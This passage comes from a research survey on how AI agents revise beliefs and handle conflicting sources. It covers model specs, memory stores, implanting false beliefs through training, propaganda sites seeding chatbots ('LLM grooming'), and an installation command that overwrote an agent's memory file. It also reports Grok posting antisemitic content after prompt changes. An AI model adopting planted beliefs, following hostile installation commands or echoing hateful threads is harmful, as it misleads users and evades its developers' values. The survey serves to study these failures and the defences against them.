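OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version groups its guidance under five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Another is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

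OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an update in August had already clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions like "Which came first, the Grand Canyon or the Flood?" OpenAI explained with an earlier version that, on contested subjects, its models should default to objectivity, avoid steering users with an agenda, and be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. A default of objectivity is itself part of a worldview, like the rules in that deeper layer.

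The Spec has contained less about what the model is. Versions from 2025 told the model not to claim confidently that it was or was not conscious. The latest version calls the model GPT, while earlier ones called it "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution. He regrets that OpenAI dropped sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and disputes that these were matters of style.

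A written principle can take the place of a belief when a model acts. Under one rule Mowshowitz quotes, GPT has to assume that what it does can have real side effects, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it not to. GPT may well suspect that it is in a test, and the rule does not address that suspicion, only what GPT should assume when it acts.

OpenAI trains its models to follow its *Model Spec*. In one of its methods, deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of safety policies and practices reasoning about them before it answers. At run time, developers and users add their own instructions, which the model should follow within the Spec's limits. OpenAI can also adjust behavior through system messages, but the *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out customization that overrides any principle above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind.

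OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October revision of its Model Spec, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026). The company measures the gap with a set of tests that Guo and Wolfe announced in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). Outside studies have also found gaps, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes them as significant despite developers' promises.

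Sometimes the written principles are flawed. Anthropic generated over 300,000 queries that forced models from four companies to trade off one value against another. The models had distinct priorities, and the researchers found thousands of cases where a company's specification contradicted itself or was open to several readings. Neither AGM nor SNePS could repair such a contradiction automatically, because the principles are written in ordinary prose. A model has to interpret the contradiction, and two models may interpret it differently.

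### Stored notes

The weights stay the same while an agent works, so anything it needs to remember between sessions has to be stored elsewhere. The simplest arrangement is a folder of text files that the agent reads when it starts and edits as it works. This folder is the easiest of the three places to inspect, since a user can open a file and delete a line.

Files become unwieldy once there are thousands of notes. Mem0, a memory system that Prateek Chhikara and colleagues described in 2025, handles them like this:

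1. After each exchange, a language model picks out facts that seem worth keeping.
2. The system searches its store for the existing notes with the most similar meaning.
3. The language model compares the new fact with those notes and decides whether to add it, update an old note, delete one, or change nothing.
4. When the agent later needs information, the system searches by meaning again and puts the best matches in the prompt.

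Step 3 is a form of belief revision, but no formal theory governs it. The language model chooses which note to keep. It should choose correctly when a user has moved from Leeds to York. When two web pages give different ages for the Earth, the result depends on the model's judgment and on whether the notes record their sources.

Zep, another memory system from 2025, stores facts in a graph and records when each one was true. If a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep gives the old one an end date but keeps it in the graph, which makes mistakes easier to reverse, as in SNePS. But Zep consistently favors newer information, which is sensible for addresses but dangerous for facts like the age of the Earth. An agent that stored the geology page's figure of 4.5 billion years and then read the religious page could mark the geology figure as no longer true.

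Both systems look for conflicts only among the notes that a search brings together. Suppose an agent has separately noted that whales are fish, that all fish lay eggs, and that whales don't lay eggs. Any two of these are consistent, so the agent may miss the contradiction unless it sees all three at once. The notes can also conflict with the weights. An agent with a note that the bridge on Mill Lane is closed will probably rely on it, because the weights contain little about the bridge. It has much more reason to resist a note that the Earth is 6,000 years old.

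Most notes are about the user or the task, so they pass the storage and consultation tests more easily than the test of generality. OpenAI's guidance reflects this focus. Newsroom America reports that the new Spec has a subsection on how memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Mowshowitz summarizes the advice as adjusting to what the model knows about the user without overgeneralizing, and working the information in silently or naturally where possible. A model can silently apply a preference for short answers, but when it uses a stored claim about the world, the user needs to know that the claim came from an old note.

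### BeliefBank and its successors

In 2021, before agents with memory became common, Nora Kassner and colleagues built a stricter kind of store called BeliefBank. A language model's answers about plants and animals often contradicted one another, so it was hard to tell what the model believed. BeliefBank kept the answers in an explicit list of beliefs and used a separate program to make them consistent.

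Each belief in BeliefBank had a weight, based on the model's confidence, and the researchers supplied rules that linked beliefs. The program then looked for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total cost, where it cost something to reverse a belief or break a rule. Suppose a model has given these answers:

- The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old: true, with weight 0.9.
- Some fossils are 100 million years old: true, with weight 0.8.
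- The Earth is about 6,000 years old: true, with weight 0.6.

Suppose also that one rule forbids the Earth from having both ages, another forbids such old fossils on such a young Earth, and breaking either rule adds a penalty of 1. Keeping all three answers breaks both rules, for a total penalty of 2. Reversing the first two gives a penalty of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Reversing only the third gives 0.6, so the program marks the 6,000-year figure as false.

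BeliefBank also added relevant beliefs from its store to the prompt for each new question, to guide the model's answer. In tests, the two mechanisms together made the answers more consistent and more accurate.

The method works poorly when the model's confident beliefs are wrong. If the belief in a young Earth had carried a weight of 1.8, the program would have reversed the other two beliefs. The method also needed someone to write the rules. Eric Mitchell and colleagues removed this requirement in 2022 with ConCoRD, which uses a second model to judge whether two answers contradict each other. In 2023, Kassner and colleagues presented REFLEX, which asks the language model for reasons for and against each answer, then for reasons behind those, to build a network of beliefs that it then reconciles. REFLEX made the models 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent without reducing their overall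 accuracy.

Later work has mostly gone in two directions. Some researchers train the model itself to respect logical rules, which makes a separate store unnecessary but again makes the beliefs hard to read. Memory systems such as Mem0 and Zep keep the readable store but rely on a language model to check a few notes at a time for consistency. These systems are more flexible, because notes can be about anything and nobody has to write rules. But they lack BeliefBank's most useful feature for handling rival worldviews, a procedure that weighed all the connected beliefs together.

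### Do language models have beliefs?

All of this describes language models as though they have beliefs, which some philosophers and computer scientists dispute. The answer depends partly on what a belief requires. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it is a reliable way to predict what it does. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed stricter standards for language models in 2024. They look for an internal state that satisfies four conditions:

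- Accuracy: it generally matches the truth on subjects that the model knows about.
- Coherence: it follows basic logic, so a model that represents a statement as true should represent its negation as false.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its answers.

Some evidence from inside language models supports the view that they have beliefs. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for example to separate true statements from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that such probes often worked on new subjects, and that altering the activity they detected could make a model treat a false statement as true. These findings bear on both uniformity and use.

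Slocum and colleagues found that a standard probe mostly classified their implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that appeared only in the prompt, which models often dropped under pressure. A positive reading from such a probe is therefore weak evidence of firm belief.

They then tried to train a probe specifically to catch implanted falsehoods, using 20 false and 20 true implanted facts in a smaller model. It caught most of the false ones but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still have believed the ones the probe caught, because synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected that difference.

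Sutradhar and Roger looked for doubt more directly with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's internal activity into words midway through processing. When the original model processed a false claim from the slot, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared unusually often. After training, they appeared about as rarely as for true claims. This suggests that the trained model was not privately rejecting the claim while pretending to accept it. However, they had fitted the lens to the original model, so it might miss doubts that the trained model represented differently.

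A simpler test is whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested language models this way, using 328 phrasings of 38 relations, such as where a person was born. All the models were inconsistent. They were tiny by current standards, but the 2025 model that both used and rejected the inverse cube law had a similar problem.

More broadly, Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only estimates which words are likely to come next. It can't check a claim against the world and revise it, which he considers part of believing something. Shanahan and others have also suggested that a chatbot is better understood as playing a character. On this view, a model trained on documents about hot ovens has learned to play someone who bakes at 450°F.

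In 2023, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect what a model believed, and found that some failed on simple negations. A probe that correctly labels "Paris is in France" true but gets "Paris is not in France" wrong is probably detecting something other than belief.

The objection that language models can't check their beliefs against the world is weaker for agents than for bare models. An agent that reads in its notes that the bridge on Mill Lane is closed can look at a traffic camera, see cars crossing, and correct the note. The objection that a model only plays a character is harder to answer, because a model that plays a part consistently enough does everything a believer would do. But an engineer who wants to predict the agent may not need to settle this, because the character's beliefs affect what the agent does either way. If the character believes an oven should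 be set to 450°F, the oven software it writes will use that temperature.

By the practical definition of belief used for the other designs, whether a model believes an implanted claim can vary from one claim to the next. The model in the cake experiment believed that cakes bake at 450°F. The model in the gravity experiment believed the inverse cube law while it was solving physics problems, and there may be no further fact about what it believed the rest of the time. It is still unknown whether a model can hold a whole worldview as firmly as the claim about cakes, because Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts and left connected systems of belief, and beliefs about values, to later work.

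## What happens when language-model agents read contradictory accounts online

Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs mainly through training. An agent that browses the web instead meets false claims as text in its prompt, where they may clash with its training or with other text. Researchers call such clashes knowledge conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds:

- In a context-memory conflict, a page contradicts what the model learned in training.
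- In an inter-context conflict, two pages in the prompt contradict each other.
- In an intra-memory conflict, the weights themselves support different answers, so the model's reply changes when somebody rewords the question.

An agent that reads both pages about the Earth's age could have all three at once, because its training data probably contained both figures too.

A claim can affect an agent for one session through its prompt, or for longer through its notes or weights. Most experiments have tested only a single session.

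### One page against the trained answer

Early experiments seemed to give inconsistent results on whether language models follow the text they read or what they learned in training when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of these experiments. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a key name in a passage with a different one, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later wrote fluent passages supporting a false answer, and models adopted it 96% of the time.

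*Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Swapping a name can make a passage incoherent. Changing "4.5 billion" to "6,000" on the geology page would still leave the rest of the page about the slow decay of uranium, whereas the whole religious page is an argument for its figure.

An agent's answer also depends on how many pages it reads. When Chen and colleagues gave models 50 to 100 passages in 2022, the models fell back on a memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time. But if the prompt contains one source that agrees with the model's training and one that doesn't, the model tends to follow the one that agrees. So an agent is probably safer reading both pages about the Earth than only the religious one.

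These were mostly older models, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Three Regimes* reports that Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on questions it could answer from its training. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction. The plausibility matters because a model has much less reason to reject a wrong date for a minor treaty than the claim that the Earth is only a few thousand years old.

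*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were more likely to resist what they read when it concerned a fact that was changeable or disputed, and that this was the strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance. Models might be expected to be easiest to persuade about such facts, since their training data contains several versions of them. The resistance could protect an agent from propaganda on a disputed subject, but it is unhelpful when a country has a new prime minister and the agent needs to believe the news.

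Some researchers have looked inside models for a mechanism that determines whether an answer comes from the prompt or from the model's memory. They concentrated on attention heads, the components that move information between words, and at first some heads seemed to support one source and some the other. *Memory vs. Context?* describes a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. An engineer therefore can't rely on adjusting one head to make a model answer from its training.

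### Two sources against each other

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models choose between sources when training can't help them. They changed one detail, such as a person's nationality, in each of a set of descriptions of fictional people, buildings and companies. The model saw two small tables that gave different versions of this detail and had to choose an answer. The study used 7,440 such pairs and 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

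The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because models often favor an answer for its position. They measured how much a source's name changed the model's choice. For example, a model might give the first table a 50% chance of being right when neither table has a source. If this rises to 62% when the first table comes from a government agency and the second from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points.

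All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers had more influence. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

This ranking is reasonable for a person's date of birth, but less so for a claim in which a government has a stake. It is also hard to discover by asking the models. When Schuster and colleagues asked them directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the models' behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons.

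The ranking didn't survive repetition. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways and measured how far each one moved the models' preferences:

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, whose table appeared twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 |

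In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, they kept the government's version, although as many people supported the social media version as in the first case. So the models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of witnesses. This mistake is worse than the one NARS makes with reposts, because NARS would have given the second user some weight.

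Schuster and colleagues also let the models answer "Can't be answered", which is the right answer when two equally plausible tables have no sources. OSCAR would accept neither table's claim in that situation. Most of the models still chose one table's answer, and three of them gave "Can't be answered" a probability of only 0.2% to 1%. The highest probability was 59%, from a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

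The models in this experiment had to answer without reasoning first. A leading model of late 2026 that can reason about its sources may do better, especially when the copies are identical.

### Longer reading and debate

An agent may work for hours and read the equivalent of several books. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how this affects its opinions. They asked a model a question, gave it a long task, and then asked the question again. There were four tasks:

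- In debates, two models that disagreed argued for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or whether to answer a risky request.
- In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy.
- In reading, the model received up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, then answered survey questions on subjects like gun control.
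- In research, the model searched the web for material on the same topics and wrote a report.

The table shows how often each model's stated position changed, in percent. The persuasion column is for the technique of presenting facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
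| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

The large numbers for debate are less alarming than they look, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answer and never changing position after ten rounds of argument would also be a fault. The changes are more worrying when the question was whether to help with a risky request. Part of every figure may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since models sometimes answer the same question differently even when they have read nothing in between.

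The reading results are closer to what happens to an agent online, because nobody was trying to persuade the model. Its stated opinions moved towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts had more effect than progressive ones, probably because the models leaned progressive at the start and had further to move. With two conservative texts, the effect generally grew as the model read 5,000, 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens. With two progressive texts, the model usually changed its answer early or not at all.

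Language models changed their opinions less after doing research than after reading. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, instead of reading whole books. If so, an ordinary design choice gives agents some protection against being swayed, and that protection could disappear as they start to read longer documents.

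The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each choice of tool implied an opinion, such as booking a vegan restaurant. The models' actions changed too, but not always by the same amount as their statements. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its stated position 13% of the time and its actions 26% of the time. In persuasive conversations, stated opinions changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing in later rounds. A developer who checks only an agent's stated opinions could therefore miss part of the change.

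### Changes in notes and weights

All of these shifts depended on text in the prompt, so a new session would start without them unless the agent had saved something. There is much less evidence about what happens when agents do save something. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) describes a testbed for agents whose stored memories come from several sources, each distorting the facts in its own direction. An agent could learn to correct for these distortions, for example if one source always exaggerated how much the user exercised. That would be harder with claims from the web, because the agent rarely finds out which version was right.

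Changes to the weights can last longer. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued training four small models on posts from X, formerly Twitter. One group of posts was "junk", defined as posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each group contained about 1.2 million tokens, and all the models then had the same short instruction training.

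For Llama 3 8B, the results on three tests were:

| Test | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with reasoning (% correct) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding and using information in long texts (score) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

Most of the wrong answers on the science questions came from skipped reasoning, where the model answered without thinking or began a plan and didn't finish it. Posts' popularity damaged reasoning more than their shortness did, which is surprising because the number of likes is not part of a post's text. Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model with 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but its science score was still 17.3 points below the original.

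This experiment measured abilities and habits, not beliefs about the world, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. Some of the harm came from the extra training itself, as the scores after the control posts show. But a model that skips steps would be worse at comparing two sources, whatever it believed. This change requires further training, so browsing X would not cause it.

### The Pravda network

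Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attempt to influence language models is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian web domains that copy material from Russian state media and similar sources in dozens of languages. By one estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. Several research groups concluded from this that the network publishes for search engines and AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

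*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Moscow-based network. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither.

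Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In April 2025, they had put 13 prompts to four chatbots, with repeated runs from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 responses supported a false claim.

Different scoring explains part of the gap. NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only responses that confirmed the claim. The two studies' results are much closer for links to Pravda articles, which take less judgment to count. The chatbots linked to these articles in 56 of NewsGuard's 450 responses (12%) and 34 of the other study's 416 (8%).

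The wording of the questions also mattered. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda sites in the answers. But when NewsGuard asked a neutral question, whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four chatbots said they had. The studies also used different chatbots and claims, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed.

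Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the links to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. All 34 links came from ten prompts about obscure claims. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced 96 responses and no links. They argue that if the network had influenced the models more generally, it would have turned up across all kinds of questions.

This is good evidence about where the problem occurs, but weaker evidence about intentions. Someone trying to mislead chatbots would do well to write about topics that nobody else covers, so a data void and deliberate grooming can occur together. An article on the website Lawfare treats some failures as a by-product of widely spread stories and others as the result of direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. The chatbots in the second study were also connected to search engines, so their links to Pravda sites are weak evidence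 about whether the articles had affected the weights.

### Why later audits still disagree

Figures from 2026 audits vary even more widely. In July, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reported that the think tank Demos had studied 3,000 answers from five models to questions about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly refuted them.

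GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention, such as a supposed Russian capture of the town of Volnoye. Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%. They often attributed the claim or added a warning, but Claude presented it as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

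Mistral's answers about Volnoye also varied over eight attempts. Some found no evidence of a capture, some reported one with or without a warning, and some stated it as fact. An audit that used each question only once would miss this variation.

In December, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) described the largest audit so far. Greene and Shapiro used a system to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 responses from five models. Fewer than 10% of responses to questions about propaganda narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions. When models gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

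| Audit | Responses | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 15 false claims, often in leading or hostile wording | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Known false claims, mostly obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, according to InternetUA | 3,000 | Claims by one propaganda organization | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI | 256 | Subjects with almost no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |
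| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Propaganda themes and ordinary news | Under 10% agreed with the narrative |

Greene and Shapiro blame the high figures in earlier work mainly on small samples. A larger sample would make a rate more precise but wouldn't change it much if the questions were of the same kind. Their stronger criticism, in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, is that earlier audits often lacked a clear account of how the questions were constructed. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the range in the table.

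This evidence suggests that a false page about the bridge on Mill Lane is more likely to mislead an agent than the religious page about the Earth is, because the bridge page may be the only one the agent's search returns.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that Grok's developer, xAI, acknowledged the posts and was removing them. The posts are therefore well established, but their cause is less certain because the detailed explanation comes from xAI.

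Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes that explanation at length. An update on the evening of 7 July had added old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human. xAI tested the instructions separately and found that these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of its core values.

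On this account, Grok's instructions in effect told it to adopt the outlook of whatever it was reading. The change was confined to the prompt, and xAI removed the old code in response. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different instruction from the same week, which told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She adds that Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed. Both explanations could be right, since an instruction to match the tone of a thread does the most harm to a model that has already learned to imitate such threads. In later posts, Grok called the episode a bug, but a chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence about its code.

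### A religion on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents and more than 4 million posts there, but noted debates about how many participants were really people. Within days of the site's opening, some agents were posting about a religion called Crustafarianism, with scriptures, sermons and a theology in which consciousness is a kind of molting.

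*Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes this as a religion that emerged organically, but it reports only 153 posts and 51 subscribers on the religion's forum, at a time when the site had 27,269 agents. Fewer than one agent in 500 had subscribed. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) more cautiously suggests that the religious language came from templates in the agents' prompts, coordination among the agents, or both.

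*Mind Viruses* (2026) traced the posts and found that a single agent had written most of them. Other agents contributed, and some continued for a while after the main one slowed. People may also have spread the religion by reading about it and telling their agents to join. The study concludes that probably no idea had spread from agent to agent on Moltbook, despite several attempts. It cites another analysis that attributed much of the site's "emergent" behavior to people with bots, though the exact share remains unclear.

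An agent joined the religion by running an installation command from the religion's website. The command overwrote the agent's memory and a file called SOUL.md with versions that contained the religion's gospel. An agent that reads such a file whenever it starts could carry the beliefs into every later session. Because the agent's notes were replaced by a program it ran, and no argument had persuaded it, this is a problem of computer security as much as one of belief revision.

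### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer, and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original ranking of sources.

They had more success with training. They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and used one as a teacher for the other:

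1. The teacher, which never changes, answers a prompt with two conflicting tables (U).
2. The student answers the same prompt, and also a version in which one table appears twice (R).
3. Training adjusts the student so that both of its answers come closer to the teacher's answer to U.

Training minimizes 0.2 × D(T(U), S(U)) + 0.8 × D(T(U), S(R)), where T and S are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student, and D measures how far apart they are. The first term preserves the student's normal behavior, and the second teaches it to ignore repetition. The researchers trained the student with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They combined the training with an instruction to consider credibility. All figures below are in percentage points.

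| Sources compared | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The method removed nearly four-fifths of the effect of repetition, but in one comparison it also reduced the original preference by about a quarter. It preserves the model's initial ranking of sources, so a model that wrongly favored one source over another would continue to do so, and more consistently. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in their experiment, but duplicates are harder to identify among real pages, and sometimes the agent needs to take into account that several sources agree.

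Another approach is to block unreliable sites. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. This made no clear difference to how many answers agreed with the false claims, since the counts, 10 and 13 of 34, are too small to distinguish. One likely reason is that other sites repeat the same stories. NewsGuard also warns that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains. Blocking a site also prevents an agent from reporting its claims, which a user may legitimately want to know.

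Developers can also filter the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language pages by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses competing views on some subjects, so the number of pages expressing a view doesn't show how many people hold it. Filtering is a sensible correction for repetition, but it means the developers decide which accounts of those subjects the model learns from.

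An agent could also identify the kind of conflict before it answers. If its training is out of date, it should follow the page, and if the page is propaganda, it should keep its trained answer. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for favoring one side in advance. Some make the model more faithful to what it reads, and others to its training. A third group avoids the choice by giving the user a separate answer from each source.

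Presenting several positions would suit a question about what the religious community believes, but it can mislead people about matters of fact. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 responses cited Pravda sites without supporting the false claim. A third of these presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. It is better to name the source and explain how reliable it is. On Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and said it had found no independent confirmation. Claude included a warning or contradiction of this kind in 60% of the answers in which it repeated a contested claim, compared with 20% for Mistral.

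### Texts with an outlook

Nearly all of this research concerns single facts, such as a person's nationality or who controls a town. Only a few experiments come close to testing a whole worldview.

The most suggestive result comes from a follow-up by Geng and colleagues, who tested whether the political texts had changed the models' opinions by giving them relevant facts. For each survey topic, they blacked out the sentences in a text that were closest in meaning to that topic. On a small set of conservative texts and topics, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time, both with the full texts and with the 200 most relevant sentences blacked out. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its position much less often with the full texts, and blacking out sentences did not shift its rate in a consistent direction.

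Grok 4 seems to have picked up a general outlook from the remaining sentences and applied it to subjects they barely mentioned. This is roughly what adopting a worldview would look like from outside, but it could also be imitation, in which the model continues in the style of what it has just read. Checking individual claims would miss either effect, because the text could influence the agent even if every claim in it were true.

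The language of a prompt can also influence which account a model gives. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian on Russian disinformation. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted it least when the prompts were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The study attributes this more to the mix of training texts, the languages they covered and the format of the prompt than to where a model came from. Sukhobokov and colleagues want an agent to switch between worldviews, and a model may similarly switch between rival accounts of a war, but in response to the user's language. A Russian speaker who asks what happened in a town may then get the usual account from Russian-language pages, which may differ from what happened.

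## How the designs compare, and whether an agent needs an explicit way to handle rival worldviews

In several of the older designs, the designers chose a rule for handling contradictions. A language model can also keep rival accounts apart, for example by giving one account of a war in Russian and another in Ukrainian, but nobody chose the rule it follows. The table compares these older designs with language-model agents and with the architecture that Sukhobokov and colleagues proposed in 2024.

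| Design | Where beliefs sit | Built in | Learned | Response to contradiction | Rival worldviews kept separate? | Has it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Worldview section of a knowledge base | Scientific picture, plus others with reasons they are wrong | New scientific knowledge | Discard or mark the new claim | Intended, with no method given | Not as a whole |
| NARS | Network of concepts | Rules of inference | Most beliefs | Pool the evidence | No | Yes |
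| GLAIR | Knowledge Layer | General rules and policies | What it hears, perceives and infers | Trace the assumptions responsible, then drop one by rank or ask the user | Yes, in contexts | Yes |
| Cyc and Companion | Microtheories | Most facts | Some facts from text (Companion) | Allow it between microtheories | Yes, if people set them up | Yes |
| OSCAR | Graph of arguments | Ways of reasoning | Most beliefs | Let arguments defeat one another | No | Yes, mostly |
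| Clarion | Neural networks and explicit rules | Some rules, optionally | Skills, rules and associations | Favor the stronger conclusion | No | Yes |
| Sigma | Factor graph | The questions it can have beliefs about | How probable each answer is | Multiply the evidence | No | Yes |
| MBCA | Neural networks and symbols | Starting knowledge | Further knowledge | Unclear | No | Reportedly |
| H-CogAff | Mainly the deliberative layer | Three layers of processing | Left open | Detect it by self-monitoring | No | No |
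| EM-ONE | Narratives that critics consult | Narratives and critics | Unclear | Detect it, given a suitable critic | No | Yes |
| CAMAL and SMCA | Belief stores of one or more agents | Motives and plans | Beliefs about events | Left to the programmer | No | Yes |
| Language-model agents | Trained weights, written principles and notes | Principles and the choice of training data | Nearly everything else | Whatever training produced | Loosely, by cues in the prompt | Yes, very widely |

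Most designs in the table handle rival worldviews in one of four ways. NARS and Sigma pool the evidence, OSCAR lets arguments defeat one another, GLAIR and Cyc separate claims by context, and language-model agents rely on training. Pooling and defeat work towards a single answer, so they suit the question "How old is the Earth?" Separating claims by context suits "What does the religious community believe?", but somebody still has to decide which context describes the Earth. Training usually produces good answers to both questions, but an engineer can't see why or count on a good answer to the next question.

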